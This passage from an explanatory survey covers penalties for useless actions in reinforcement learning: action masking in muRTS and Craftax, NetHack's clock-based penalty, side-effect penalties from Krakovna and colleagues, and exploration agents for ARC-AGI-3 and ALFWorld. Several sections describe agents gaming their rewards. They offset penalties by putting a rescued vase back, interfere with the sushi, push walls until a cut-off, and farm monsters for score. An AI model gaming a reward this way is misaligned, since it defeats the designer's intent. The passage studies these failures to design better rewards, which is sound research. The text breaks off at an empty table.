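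Removing the mask did more damage in *Craftax*, a game of exploration and crafting. Zabounidis and colleagues report that one masked agent's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, while a similar agent trained without a mask scored 43.9. The version that also learned to predict which actions are valid scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions. Using its predictions therefore lowered its score by 5.6 points, although it scored only 0.7 points below the agent trained without a mask.

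The unmasked agent in *Craftax* eventually nearly caught up with the masked one, but its probability of descending a staircase stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames, even when it was standing on one. Huang and Ontañón trained for only 500,000 steps, so some of their agents on the larger maps might have learned with more training.

They also tried a compromise that uses the mask to choose actions but ignores it when calculating the update. Training then lowers the scores of invalid actions whenever it reinforces a valid one. On the smallest map, this agent scored 59.61 because it learned to cross the map and harvest more resources. But its policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of training to reach a score of 40. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation* (2026), on optical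 networks, appears to adopt the same compromise, because the network learns better features when masked actions still affect its training.

### Letting a second agent learn from the shaped reward

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) aims to keep the faster learning that a shaped reward brings without its unintended incentives. It trains two agents on the same games. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the task's own, sparse reward. The auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions at first, and in the main versions of the method its share then falls to 0.

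The researchers tested this on three μRTS tasks, with ten runs each. All agents used masking, so the shaped rewards included bonuses for progress rather than penalties for invalid actions. The table shows the average reward under each task's own definition. For the last task, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The short handover took 1 million steps and the long one took 7 million.

| Training | Attack the enemy | Build combat units | Defeat a random opponent |
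|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

In the second task, the agent with the shaped reward and the one with the short handover built about the same number of units, but the shaped agent first harvested everything on the map, probably because those rewards were easy to get, and only then built combat units. With the short handover, the main agent did both at once. In one example it had three combat units by time step 890, compared with 1,410 for the shaped agent. The shaped agent would have been undefended against an early attack.

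The length of the handover needs tuning, like the size of a penalty. The short handover was not enough to beat the random opponent. The long one worked better there, but in the building task it taught the main agent to harvest everything first, like its guide. Both guided versions in the table also skipped updates from batches of experience without any task reward. When they didn't skip these updates, the short handover scored only 2.95 in the building task and the long one only 0.11 against the opponent, but the long one did better in the building task, at 8.31.

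A designer could give a no-effect penalty to the auxiliary agent in the same way, so that the main agent would have no incentive to move back and forth or take other pointless actions to avoid the penalty. This would not help if the penalty were too large for the auxiliary agent to learn the task, because an auxiliary agent that did nothing all game would rarely lead the main agent to a reward.

### Learning the list of valid actions

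Masking requires a list of valid actions, which can take a lot of computation to produce. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of building design, where checking whether a single change is allowed may take extensive simulations. The paper calls penalties "fundamentally flawed" as a way to learn what is allowed. A penalty mixes information that is certain, that the action is invalid, with rewards that vary by chance. Once an action is known to be invalid in a state, there is no reason to try it there again.

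Their alternative is to learn the mask separately. They describe every action in every state by d known numbers and assume that a weighted sum of these numbers is positive exactly when the action is valid. Each attempt reveals the sum, which gives one equation for the unknown weights. After d independent attempts, the agent can work out which actions are valid in every state, including those it has never visited, so it makes at most d mistakes.

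Real environments, such as games, usually show only that an action failed, not by how much. In the model, an invalid action also ends the useful part of the episode, whereas a push against a wall wastes one step.

### Would a DQN do better?

A DQN might cope better with a large penalty than PPO did. Its replay buffer would keep the first successful harvests for many later updates. Its targets also use the value of the best next action, so penalties from random exploration would not lower the values of earlier states. In the harvesting example, it would estimate the value of the right direction separately from the values of the three wrong ones.

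However, a standard DQN needs one output for each complete action, or about 2.4 million outputs on the 4×4 map and 3 billion on the 24×24 map. The PPO network needed only 68 and 1,188 because it chose the square, the action type and the other details separately. A DQN could also score the parts separately, as the text-game agents did with verbs and objects, but then it might be unable to rank every invalid combination below the valid ones.

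## NetHack: deciding what counts as having no effect

In μRTS, a program can work out from the rules which actions are invalid. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has many more commands, and whether a command does anything depends on the situation. The player explores more than 50 levels drawn with text characters, looking for an amulet. The game is turn-based, so the monsters move only when the player uses a turn.

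In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a practice environment with 93 actions. Sixteen are movements, and the rest are commands such as eating, kicking and reading. They defined seven tasks, such as finding the stairs or collecting gold. In all of them, the agent loses 0.001 for any action that does not advance the game's clock. Their examples are walking into a wall and navigating a menu.

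### A penalty of 0.001 or 0.01

In the staircase task, reaching the stairs earns 100 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent that wasted every step would lose 1 in total, or 1% of the reward for success. During training, Küttler and colleagues also replaced each reward r with tanh(r/100), which keeps rewards between −1 and 1. Reaching the stairs then earns 0.76, and a wasted action loses 0.00001.

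A penalty this small hardly changes the action gap. Suppose a DQN used these rewards with a discount factor of 0.999, as some of the agents in the paper did. Even without a penalty, a wasted action on the square beside the stairs would be worth 0.00076 less than taking the stairs, and the penalty would widen this gap by about 1%. The agents in the paper found the stairs in 50% to 91% of episodes, depending on character and training method. All of them trained with the penalty, so these results don't show whether it helped.

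The released software has a larger default penalty. The documentation for MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels with NetHack's rules, lists it as 0.01 among the settings inherited from the NetHack environment. According to MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, reaching the stairs earns 1 instead of 100. Relative to the main reward, the penalty is therefore a thousand times as large as in the paper, and 100 wasted actions cancel the reward for reaching the stairs. For an agent beside the stairs, with the same discount factor, the penalty would widen the action gap from 0.001 to 0.011.

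The software also has five modes for calculating the penalty: constant (the default), linear, square, exp and always. Judging by their names, linear, square and exp make the penalty grow with the number of steps for which the game clock has not advanced. If a linear penalty starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 each time, the penalties for ten such steps in a row add up to 0.55, compared with 0.10 for a constant penalty of 0.01. That would discourage an agent from pushing against a wall, but also from working through a long menu.

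### What the clock test gets wrong

Some actions that take no game time are necessary. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) explains that to eat, for example, the agent has to give the command and then press the key for one of the items it carries. The first key press only opens a prompt, so no game time passes and the agent loses reward. Zapping a wand can take three key presses, for the command, the wand and the direction, and the agent loses 0.01 for each of the first two. This total penalty of 0.02 is small compared with the benefit of killing a dangerous monster, but an agent that has never completed the sequence has received only the penalty.

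*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* has the program choose a random item after each eat command. Removing useless keys from the agent's choices is harder because a key's meaning can change. Küttler and colleagues give the example of S, which normally saves the game and exits but can also select a menu item.

Commands that only provide information, such as looking at what is on the floor, take no game time either. The clock test therefore penalises them, just as a comparison of game states would penalise "look" in a text adventure. Küttler and colleagues made one of these commands, the one that displays the inventory, less necessary by always including the inventory in the observation.

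Waiting and searching advance the game clock, so they incur no penalty. This is useful because an agent often has to search for hidden doors before it can leave a level, and it can wait for a monster to pass without losing reward. But it can also wait forever without being penalized. The game discourages this by making the character hungrier every turn, and *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) notes that starvation is a common cause of death.

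The agent in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* learned a sequence of three actions that makes its character wait and heal for 99 in-game steps. The first two actions appear only to enter the number of steps, so the clock test would penalise them. The test would not penalise an agent for giving the wait command 99 times, although that takes far more decisions.

The test also penalizes walking into a wall, which takes no time, but not kicking one, which takes a turn and can injure the character. One of Küttler and colleagues' wizards died from kicking a wall in one of the five highest-scoring of its last 1,000 games.

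The clock can advance without the agent making progress. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters as they appeared. This raised their scores without bringing them closer to the amulet, and every fight advanced the clock.

### Ending the episode instead

Some later projects end the episode when game time hasn't advanced for too many steps. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) used the competition's settings, which stop a game after 150 agent steps without any game time passing. They explain that such an agent is taking meaningless actions or is stuck in a menu. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) used the same cut-off for language models that play NetHack. They also limited each game to 5,000 steps, all of which an agent stuck in a menu from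 the start would waste if the cut-off didn't stop it after 150.

The cut-off creates different incentives from a penalty. An agent can open menus and ask for information without being penalized, as long as it uses a turn before the limit. It can also push against a wall 149 times, wait one turn and start again.

In a state with value V, most pushes still have an action gap of only (1 − γ)V. Only the last push before the cut-off loses all of V, assuming the program treats the cut-off as an ending with no further reward. If the agent can't observe how many steps have passed, it can't distinguish that push from the others. When it keeps pushing until the game stops, one push in 150 ends the episode, which lowers the estimated value of a push by about V/150 on average. With γ = 0.999, as in Sullivan and colleagues' experiments, the gap becomes nearly eight times as large.

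The cut-off therefore acts somewhat like a small no-effect penalty that grows with the reward the agent could lose. But an agent that usually stops after 20 or 30 pushes never experiences the loss, so it gets no such signal.

A cut-off can also weaken a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per push and γ = 0.999, pushing against a wall forever gives a total discounted penalty of 10. If the game stops after 150 pushes, the total is only 1.39. An agent that expects to lose more than 1.39 by playing on would do best to push until the game ends, much like the agent that takes a trapdoor out of the maze.

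A penalty affects an agent only through training, so it can't help a language model that gets stuck in the middle of a game. Cupiał and colleagues let their models choose skills, small programs that carry out a series of key presses, for example to explore a level or eat something. When a skill takes no steps, the software can add a short message to tell the model. *AutoMem* (2026) describes a MiniHack agent whose software warns it when it repeats a move or paces back and forth. A later version also switches direction when a move leaves the position unchanged. Pacing advances the clock, so neither the penalty nor the cut-off would have stopped it.

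### Three tests in one room

The clock is one of three things a program can check to decide whether an action had an effect:

- **Clock test:** the game's clock shows the same time as before.
- **Observation test:** the agent's observation is the same as before.
- **Inaction test:** the game is in the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

For the inaction test, the program copies the game before the action and lets the character in the copy wait for as many turns as the action takes. If the action takes no time, the copy stays unchanged. The program then compares the two games.

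Suppose the character is in a room with a kitten that moves every turn, and one of the walls hides a door. The table shows what each test would do. "Missed" means that a useless action incurs no penalty.

| Action | Clock test | Observation test | Inaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into a wall | charged | charged | charged |
| Open the prompt for eating | wrongly charged | free | free |
| Wait for no reason | missed | missed | charged |
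| Wait to recover health | free | free | wrongly charged |
| Search by the hidden door, but fail to find it yet | free | free | wrongly charged |
| Search and find the door | free | free | free |
| Kick a wall and get hurt | missed | missed | missed |
| Step aside for no reason | missed | missed | missed |

The observation test gives almost the same results as the clock test because the kitten changes the screen whenever a turn passes. In the table, the two tests differ only on the prompt, which appears on the screen without taking any time. Even without the kitten, the game time in Küttler and colleagues' observations would change every turn, like a ticking clock in a video frame. If the program left the time out of the comparison, it would penalise waiting in an empty room when nothing else on the screen changed.

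The kitten doesn't affect the inaction test, because the kitten moves in the copy too. This is the only one of the three tests that penalises pointless waiting. But waiting is doing nothing by definition, so the test also penalises every useful wait, such as those at the roadside and the gate, even when much of the scene is moving.

The test also requires the kitten to make the same random choices in both games. Otherwise, the kitten may end up on a different square in the copy, and the program will count waiting as having an effect. Küttler and colleagues added controls for the game's random numbers, but starting both games with the same numbers may not be enough. If searching uses up a random number that waiting does not, the kitten may move differently afterwards.

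Copying the game at every step also takes computation. Küttler and colleagues forbid agents to save and reload games during testing but do not restrict training, which is the only time a penalty is needed.

### Penalties for changing too much

Researchers developed comparisons with inaction mainly for the opposite purpose, to stop agents from changing things they should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that breaks a vase because it is standing on the shortest route. The designer could penalise breaking vases, but cannot list everything else the agent might damage. A side-effect penalty therefore applies to change in general. The agent receives

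r − β d(s, s′)

where s is the state after its action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent is penalised for something it did not do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away, which the paper calls interference.

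Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second test, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties, a behavior the paper calls offsetting.

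The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step. With this baseline, rescuing the vase counts as a change once, when it happens, and putting the vase back would not undo the penalty. The table gives the results for a penalty on making other states harder to reach, with distant states counting for less.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
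|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent takes it off the belt | The agent rescues it |
| Inaction since the start | The agent leaves it alone | The agent rescues it, then puts it back |
| Inaction for the latest step | The agent leaves it alone | The agent rescues it |

Looking back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the comparison shows no effect. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one following the agent's action and one following a step of inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare them. A no-effect penalty could use the same method to recognise that pulling a lever has an effect, even if the gate opens ten turns later.

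These tests used Q-tables in tiny grids, and the program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The researchers also chose β separately for each penalty and grid, using a measure of the intended behaviour that the agent could not observe. A designer who does not know which side effects to look for could not tune the penalty this way.

The measure d matters as well as the baseline. One option is to measure how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access over all states, so greater damage brings a larger penalty. A no-effect penalty doesn't distinguish between degrees of change, so taking one step and burning down the building both count as having an effect.

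*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tried a side-effect penalty in a more complicated world, a grid in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Its agents, trained with PPO to create some patterns and remove others, lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. With large penalties, they tended towards inaction and never completed their tasks. Some levels contained spawners, which keep producing new cells at random. In an otherwise empty region, the penalty again encouraged interference, because an agent would lose less reward by destroying the spawners than by letting them change the grid.

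### Paying to act and paying to wait

A no-effect penalty based on the inaction test can use the same baseline as a side-effect penalty, but it applies in the opposite case. Suppose a designer uses both, and measures deviation as 1 if the state differs from the baseline and 0 if it does not. The agent then receives r − c when its action has the same result as doing nothing, and r − β when its action makes a difference. This is the same as a penalty of c on every step, plus a further β − c for each action that makes a difference. If β equals c, the penalty is the same on every step. Otherwise, the combination favours waiting if β is larger and activity if c is larger.

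The two penalties can work better together if d ignores changes that the agent can reverse, as one of Krakovna and colleagues' measures does. The agent is then penalized for standing still and for breaking a vase, but not for walking across a room. Pacing isn't penalized either, so an agent that has rescued the vase would do best to pace until the 20-step episode ends, instead of staying where it is as intended.

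The definition of doing nothing also matters. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so the stepwise baseline includes a crash and the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent might judge letting go of the wheel to be the least disruptive choice. A no-effect penalty with the same baseline would add a penalty for letting go, because it applies when the agent does nothing.

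*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a side-effect penalty in deep Q-learning. The agent walks across a grid to a goal and can smash large vats or do nothing. It earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The penalty uses the agent's estimates of how much reward it could earn in imagined tasks with random rewards. In a layout with an empty vat on the shortest route, the vat survived in 3.8% of episodes without the penalty and 99.5% with it.

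In another layout, a person was trapped in the vat. The agent without the penalty smashed the vat to get through, which happened to free the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, the agent freed the person in only 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a reward based on the trapped person's situation, and the rate rose to 99.8%. A no-effect penalty could not have replaced that reward, because an agent walking round the vat changes its position at every step and would never incur one.

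## ARC-AGI-3: looking for actions that change the screen

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure how efficiently people and programs learn something new. A designer who writes a penalty for NetHack knows what each key does, but a designer working on ARC-AGI-3 has never seen the games in which the agent will be tested. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a square. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, and the only sign of success is that the next level begins.

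Many actions in ARC-AGI-3 do nothing. A game controlled by clicks has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible clicks, and most of them may land on the background. The games are turn-based and nothing moves while the agent thinks, so if the picture changes, the agent's action usually caused it. In NetHack, by contrast, a wandering kitten can also change the screen.

Before the full release, the foundation held a month-long competition in summer 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a small research company, won it with a program called StochasticGoose. The program learned which actions change the screen and tried those more often. It completed 18 levels of the hidden games and scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

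### Predicting which actions do something

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the program's documentation, describes a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. The network predicts how likely each action is to change the frame. Its input is 16 grids, one per colour, each with a 1 wherever that colour appears and a 0 elsewhere. After four convolutional layers, one output gives a probability for each of the five keys, and another does so for each of the 4,096 squares the agent could click.

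The labels come from the agent's own play. After every action, the program compares the new frame with the old one and records y = 1 if they differ and y = 0 if they match. For a predicted probability p, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the network predicts a 0.9 probability that the frame will change, the loss is 0.11 if it does and 2.30 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake leads to a large correction. A small entropy regularisation term discourages the network from concentrating its predictions on a few actions.

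The program stores up to 200,000 unique frame-action pairs in a buffer. The games are deterministic, so a duplicate would normally have the same label and add no information. When the agent reaches a new level, the program empties the buffer and resets the network. This removes habits that no longer fit, but also anything useful the agent had learned about which objects respond to clicks.

The program first samples a type of action and then, if the type is a click, a square. Suppose a level has one working button of 36 squares, and the program samples squares in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A random click hits the button 0.9% of the time. If the network predicts 0.9 for each of the button's squares and 0.01 for every other square, the chance of hitting the button rises only to 44%, because the 4,060 useless squares still have a large combined probability. If it predicts 0.001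 for those squares instead, the chance rises to 89%.

The filters are the same everywhere, so a click on one square also affects the predictions for similar-looking squares. Learning still takes many clicks. In the game vc33, the player adjusts the volumes of objects to match given heights. ARC Prize reports that StochasticGoose made nearly 350 moves in this game without any result before it began to click on things that responded.

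### A prediction instead of a penalty

StochasticGoose doesn't learn Q-values or penalize actions that change nothing. Its network learns from labelled examples, with no discount factor and no estimate of what will happen after the next frame. Finishing a level triggers a reset but isn't part of the loss.

The incentive is still similar. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0, a reward of 1 for every change and no other reward would estimate exactly this probability p. If it instead received a penalty of c for every action without effect, its estimate would be −c(1 − p), which ranks the actions in the same order. An ordinary DQN with a penalty differs mainly in that it also learns from the task's reward, which can eventually outweigh the preference for change. In StochasticGoose, nothing offsets that preference. The text-game agents that predicted which commands would fail combined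 the prediction with a DQN trained to score points.

Smit explains the choice in a Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026). He had two weeks, and training in advance on three public games would have produced a program that fitted only those games. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made little sense to him, because the only reward comes from reaching the next level. An agent never replays a level it has passed, so it has no chance to use what the reward taught it.

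He first tried training a network to predict the next frame and rewarding the agent for reaching frames the network predicted badly. When he couldn't get this to work in time, he settled on the simpler assumption that any change is worth exploring.

### Remembering what has been tried

The second-placed program, Will Dick's Blind Squirrel, completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. It builds a graph of frames linked by actions, and removes actions that change nothing or form loops. Each time it completes a level, it calculates how far each earlier frame was from the end of that level, then trains a network to rank actions by how close they bring the agent to completing the next one. It therefore learns from the task's own signal, level completion, but only after it has completed its first level.

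*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an agent that needs no training and explores using a graph of the states it has seen. The agent divides the frame into connected areas of one colour and treats each area as one click target, which reduces thousands of possible clicks to perhaps a few dozen. It sorts the areas into five groups by how much they look like buttons and starts with the most promising group. In each state, it tries an action from that group that it has not tried there before. When none is left, it takes the shortest known path to a state that still has one. It moves on to the next group only when no state it can reach has an untried action in a better group.

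The program records the result of each action and doesn't need to test it again in the same state, so an action that does nothing wastes only one step per state. StochasticGoose may repeat a useless click many times in the same state, but what it learns there carries over to new states.

In repeated eight-hour runs, the graph search solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. Of those, 16 were in the hidden games, about as many as the 18 StochasticGoose had completed there. In the official test, the graph search completed only 12 because of a bug. The program didn't mark actions that restarted the level as tried, so the agent sometimes kept repeating the same one.

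Rudakov and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. The full method solved 19 levels, compared with 9 for a random agent. In vc33, clicking on whole areas instead of single squares was enough to solve five levels, and the full graph solved no more. A version that preferred untried actions in the current state but didn't search the graph did slightly worse in one game than random clicks on areas, probably because it couldn't return to a promising state it had left.

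### A change on the screen is not progress

Avoiding useless actions helps far more in some games than in others. Suppose an agent is at the closed end of a corridor, 20 squares from the exit, and can only go left or right. If it chooses at random, it needs 420 steps on average to get out, and never pushing against the end wall only reduces that to 400. All other moves change the screen, so StochasticGoose would have no basis for preferring one direction. Its rule, like a bonus for change, rates walking back and forth as highly as leaving.

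The Undo action, which the foundation added after the preview, makes this worse because it almost always changes the screen if the previous action did. An agent that can move in four directions or undo, and rates all five actions as certain to change the screen, undoes its last move a fifth of the time.

The graph search avoids aimless repetition but can still run out of steps. In ft09, the player clicks to match a pattern. Suppose a level has 17 tiles, each with two colours, and every click changes the screen. The tiles have 131,072 possible arrangements, but a program in the preview could take at most 96,000 steps in a game. Someone who recognises the pattern needs at most 17 clicks. Rudakov and colleagues found that their method failed in the later levels of ft09 and of ls20, a maze game, because there were too many states to visit.

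The games show a bar with the number of steps left before the level restarts, which can make useless actions look effective. In the preview, Smit says, the bar didn't move after an action that did nothing, so comparing frames correctly showed whether an action had done anything. In the full benchmark, the bar moves after such actions too. An unmodified StochasticGoose would then label nearly every action as having changed the screen, predict a probability of change near 1 for all of them and play at random.

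Rudakov and colleagues hide anything that looks like a status bar before comparing frames. This also keeps the graph small, since a maze with 50 squares and a counter with 100 positions could otherwise produce 5,000 different frames. But the counter is part of the state, and with it hidden, a square looks the same with one step left as with fifty, even though the next move restarts the level when only one step is left.

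A game can respond to an action with a series of frames, such as an object sliding across the screen, so a program that checks whether the action changed anything must choose which frames to compare. For example, a locked block might shake when the agent pushes it, then settle back into place. The last frame matches the one before the push, so a program that compares only those two would count the push as useless, while one that compares all the frames would count it as effective. A person might learn from the shaking that the block may move later, but neither label captures this.

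The frame can also leave out part of the state. *Memento 3* (2026) points out that fog in the last level of ls20 hides everything except the agent's surroundings, so a program that identifies states by their frames may treat two different states as one.

### When every action counts

The preview ranked entries by the number of levels completed. The foundation also calculated a score that compared the entries' actions with those of human players, and this gave very different results.

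| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Predicts which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph and learned ranking | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Rudakov and colleagues | Graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

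Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than the graph search, which completed 12 levels with more than 250,000 actions.

The full benchmark, released in March 2026, makes efficiency the official measure. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out the rule, the score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took. The human figure h is the upper median among first-time players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25%, one that takes three times as many scores 11%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. When the foundation tests commercial models, it also stops them at five times the human figure.

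The rule works like a penalty on every step, because a useful experiment lowers the score as much as a click on the background. The size of the penalty depends on how many actions the agent has already taken. If people need 20 actions, the agent's twenty-first lowers its score for the level from 100% to 91%, while its 101st lowers it only from 4% to 3.9%. *ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as input that affects the state of the environment. Taken literally, this would exclude a click that does nothing, but the operations the paper explicitly excludes are all internal to the agent, such as reasoning and running tools.

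Smit gives three reasons why his method fell behind: the new games are much harder, the bar moves after useless actions, and the score depends on efficiency. He considers the last reason the most important. StochasticGoose was designed for about 100,000 actions per game and was meant to start acting usefully within the first thousand. If people finish a level in 20 actions, an agent that takes 1,000 scores 0.04%. Hiding the bar would have restored the signal, but the agent would still have needed far too many actions to learn from it. In vc33, people complete the first level in fewer than five actions, while StochasticGoose took nearly 350 to learn where to click.

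ARC Prize also ran programs that took up to a million random steps in the new games, to check that no level after the first could be won by chance. It had concluded from the preview that some of the games were too easy to win by random search.

### What the 2026 entries do about useless actions

Leading commercial models scored 0.5% or less when ARC-AGI-3 came out. By July, the best verified score was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

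The final results of the year, released on December 4, were even higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score without preserved reasoning, at 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware, with 72.56%.

These systems use language models, and most of the leading ones deal with useless actions by reasoning about the game instead of collecting thousands of examples. Tufa Labs' June entry, The Duck, writes and runs Python code as it plays. According to Smit, it builds a simplified model of the game in code and searches that model for a route. Only actions in the real game count, so bumping into a wall in the model does no harm. Zeng and colleagues' system also writes the rules of each game as a program, tests them against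 what has happened so far and uses the result to plan. GPT-6 Astra wrote rules in its own shorthand.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test an idea about the rules with a short batch of actions and record in a file whether it held. The file also lists ideas they have ruled out, so an agent can avoid repeating a failed experiment after the original attempt has left the model's working memory. The system has no separately learned rule for exploring.

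Reki, which came second in a June round of the offline contest, sends pictures of the board to a language model, which chooses the next one to four actions. ARC Prize (2026) describes an additional rule, "Dead-signature", which stops the program from clicking on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicking on that type never changes anything. A few clicks on grey tiles can therefore rule out all of them, whereas StochasticGoose needed hundreds of examples.

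This rule blocks actions rather than penalizing them. Like blocking commands in text games, it can remove an action the agent needs later, such as clicking a lock that responds only after the agent has found a key. Reki's developer made the rule easy to switch off so that its effect could be measured, but ARC Prize's account doesn't include a measurement.

A language model can also dismiss an action without trying it. In the interview, a member of the Tufa Labs team describes agents that solve almost all of a level in ls20 and then stop one move short of the end. The last move goes into a square that looks like it's outside the maze, so the agents conclude they can't go there. A person would try it. If people need 20 actions for the level, a failed attempt would lower the agent's score for that level by about 9%, but an agent that never makes the move scores zero for the level.

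## Household tasks in text: charging language-model agents for repeated observations

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores by reading and typing text. In a typical task, the agent has to find a mug, cool it in the fridge and put it in the coffee machine, using commands such as "take mug 1 from countertop 1". If a command is impossible, nothing in the household changes and ALFWorld always replies "Nothing happens."

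Language models have learned what a fridge is for before they start these tasks, but they still get stuck. *SkillDAG* (2026) analyses 140 episodes played by the model MiniMax-M2.7, with a limit of 30 steps each. The model failed in 46 of them, and in 32 of those it kept issuing commands that changed nothing. Most often it tried to use an object that was somewhere else without going there first.

The reply "Nothing happens." doesn't show why a command failed. In an episode from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picks up a hand towel, which fills its only hand. When it later finds a cloth and tries to take it, it gets the same reply as it would for an object that can't be picked up. The agent keeps trying to take things without putting the towel down.

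Repeating a failed action can also make further repetition more likely. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studies a language model that has to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. A failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model gets no new information that might lead it to try something else. More looping was associated with less success (correlation −0.69). Web agents also click dead links repeatedly. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether they recover by starting each test after the agent has already made the same useless click three or six times.

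### Penalising anything the agent has already read

In October 2026, Dupty and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. The program keeps a list of all the observations in the current episode. After each action, the agent receives

- r − λc, if the new observation is already on the list
- r, if it is not, and the program then adds it to the list

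Here r is the task's reward, c is one fortieth of the reward for success, and λ is a weight whose value the paper doesn't give. The calculations below set λ to 1 and, except where noted, ignore discounting.

The table compares this rule with an ordinary no-effect penalty, which checks only the previous text.

| What the agent does | Compare with the previous text | Compare with all earlier texts |
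|---|---|---|
| Types an impossible command for the first time | free | free |
| Types another impossible command straight afterwards | charged | charged |
| Types another impossible command ten steps later | free | charged |
| Walks between two places it has already seen | free | charged |
| Looks into a cupboard for the first time | free | free |

With the longer memory, the agent can no longer avoid the penalty by pacing. In the maze, with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, pacing between two squares forever is now worth −9.9 instead of 0, because only the first step leads to a new observation. That is almost as bad as pushing against the wall.

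The same change can hurt an agent that needs to wait. At the roadside, the agent could avoid the no-effect penalty by twice stepping back and returning while the car passed. Three of those four steps now incur a penalty of 0.1 each, which lowers the value of this plan from 0.961 to 0.667. Crossing at once has a value of 0.75, so the agent should now cross too early. ALFWorld doesn't have this problem, because nothing moves there unless the agent acts.

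### The same agent with and without the penalty

Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model is the policy. Its input is the task, its most recent observations and a list of the currently possible commands. It writes out its reasoning and then a command.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, they trained two copies of the model on the same games with the same settings except for c, which was 0 for one copy and 1/40 for the other. After 100 training steps, both played the same 128 episodes in household scenes from the training set and another 128 in unseen scenes.

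| | Seen scenes, no penalty | Seen scenes, penalty | Unseen scenes, no penalty | Unseen scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
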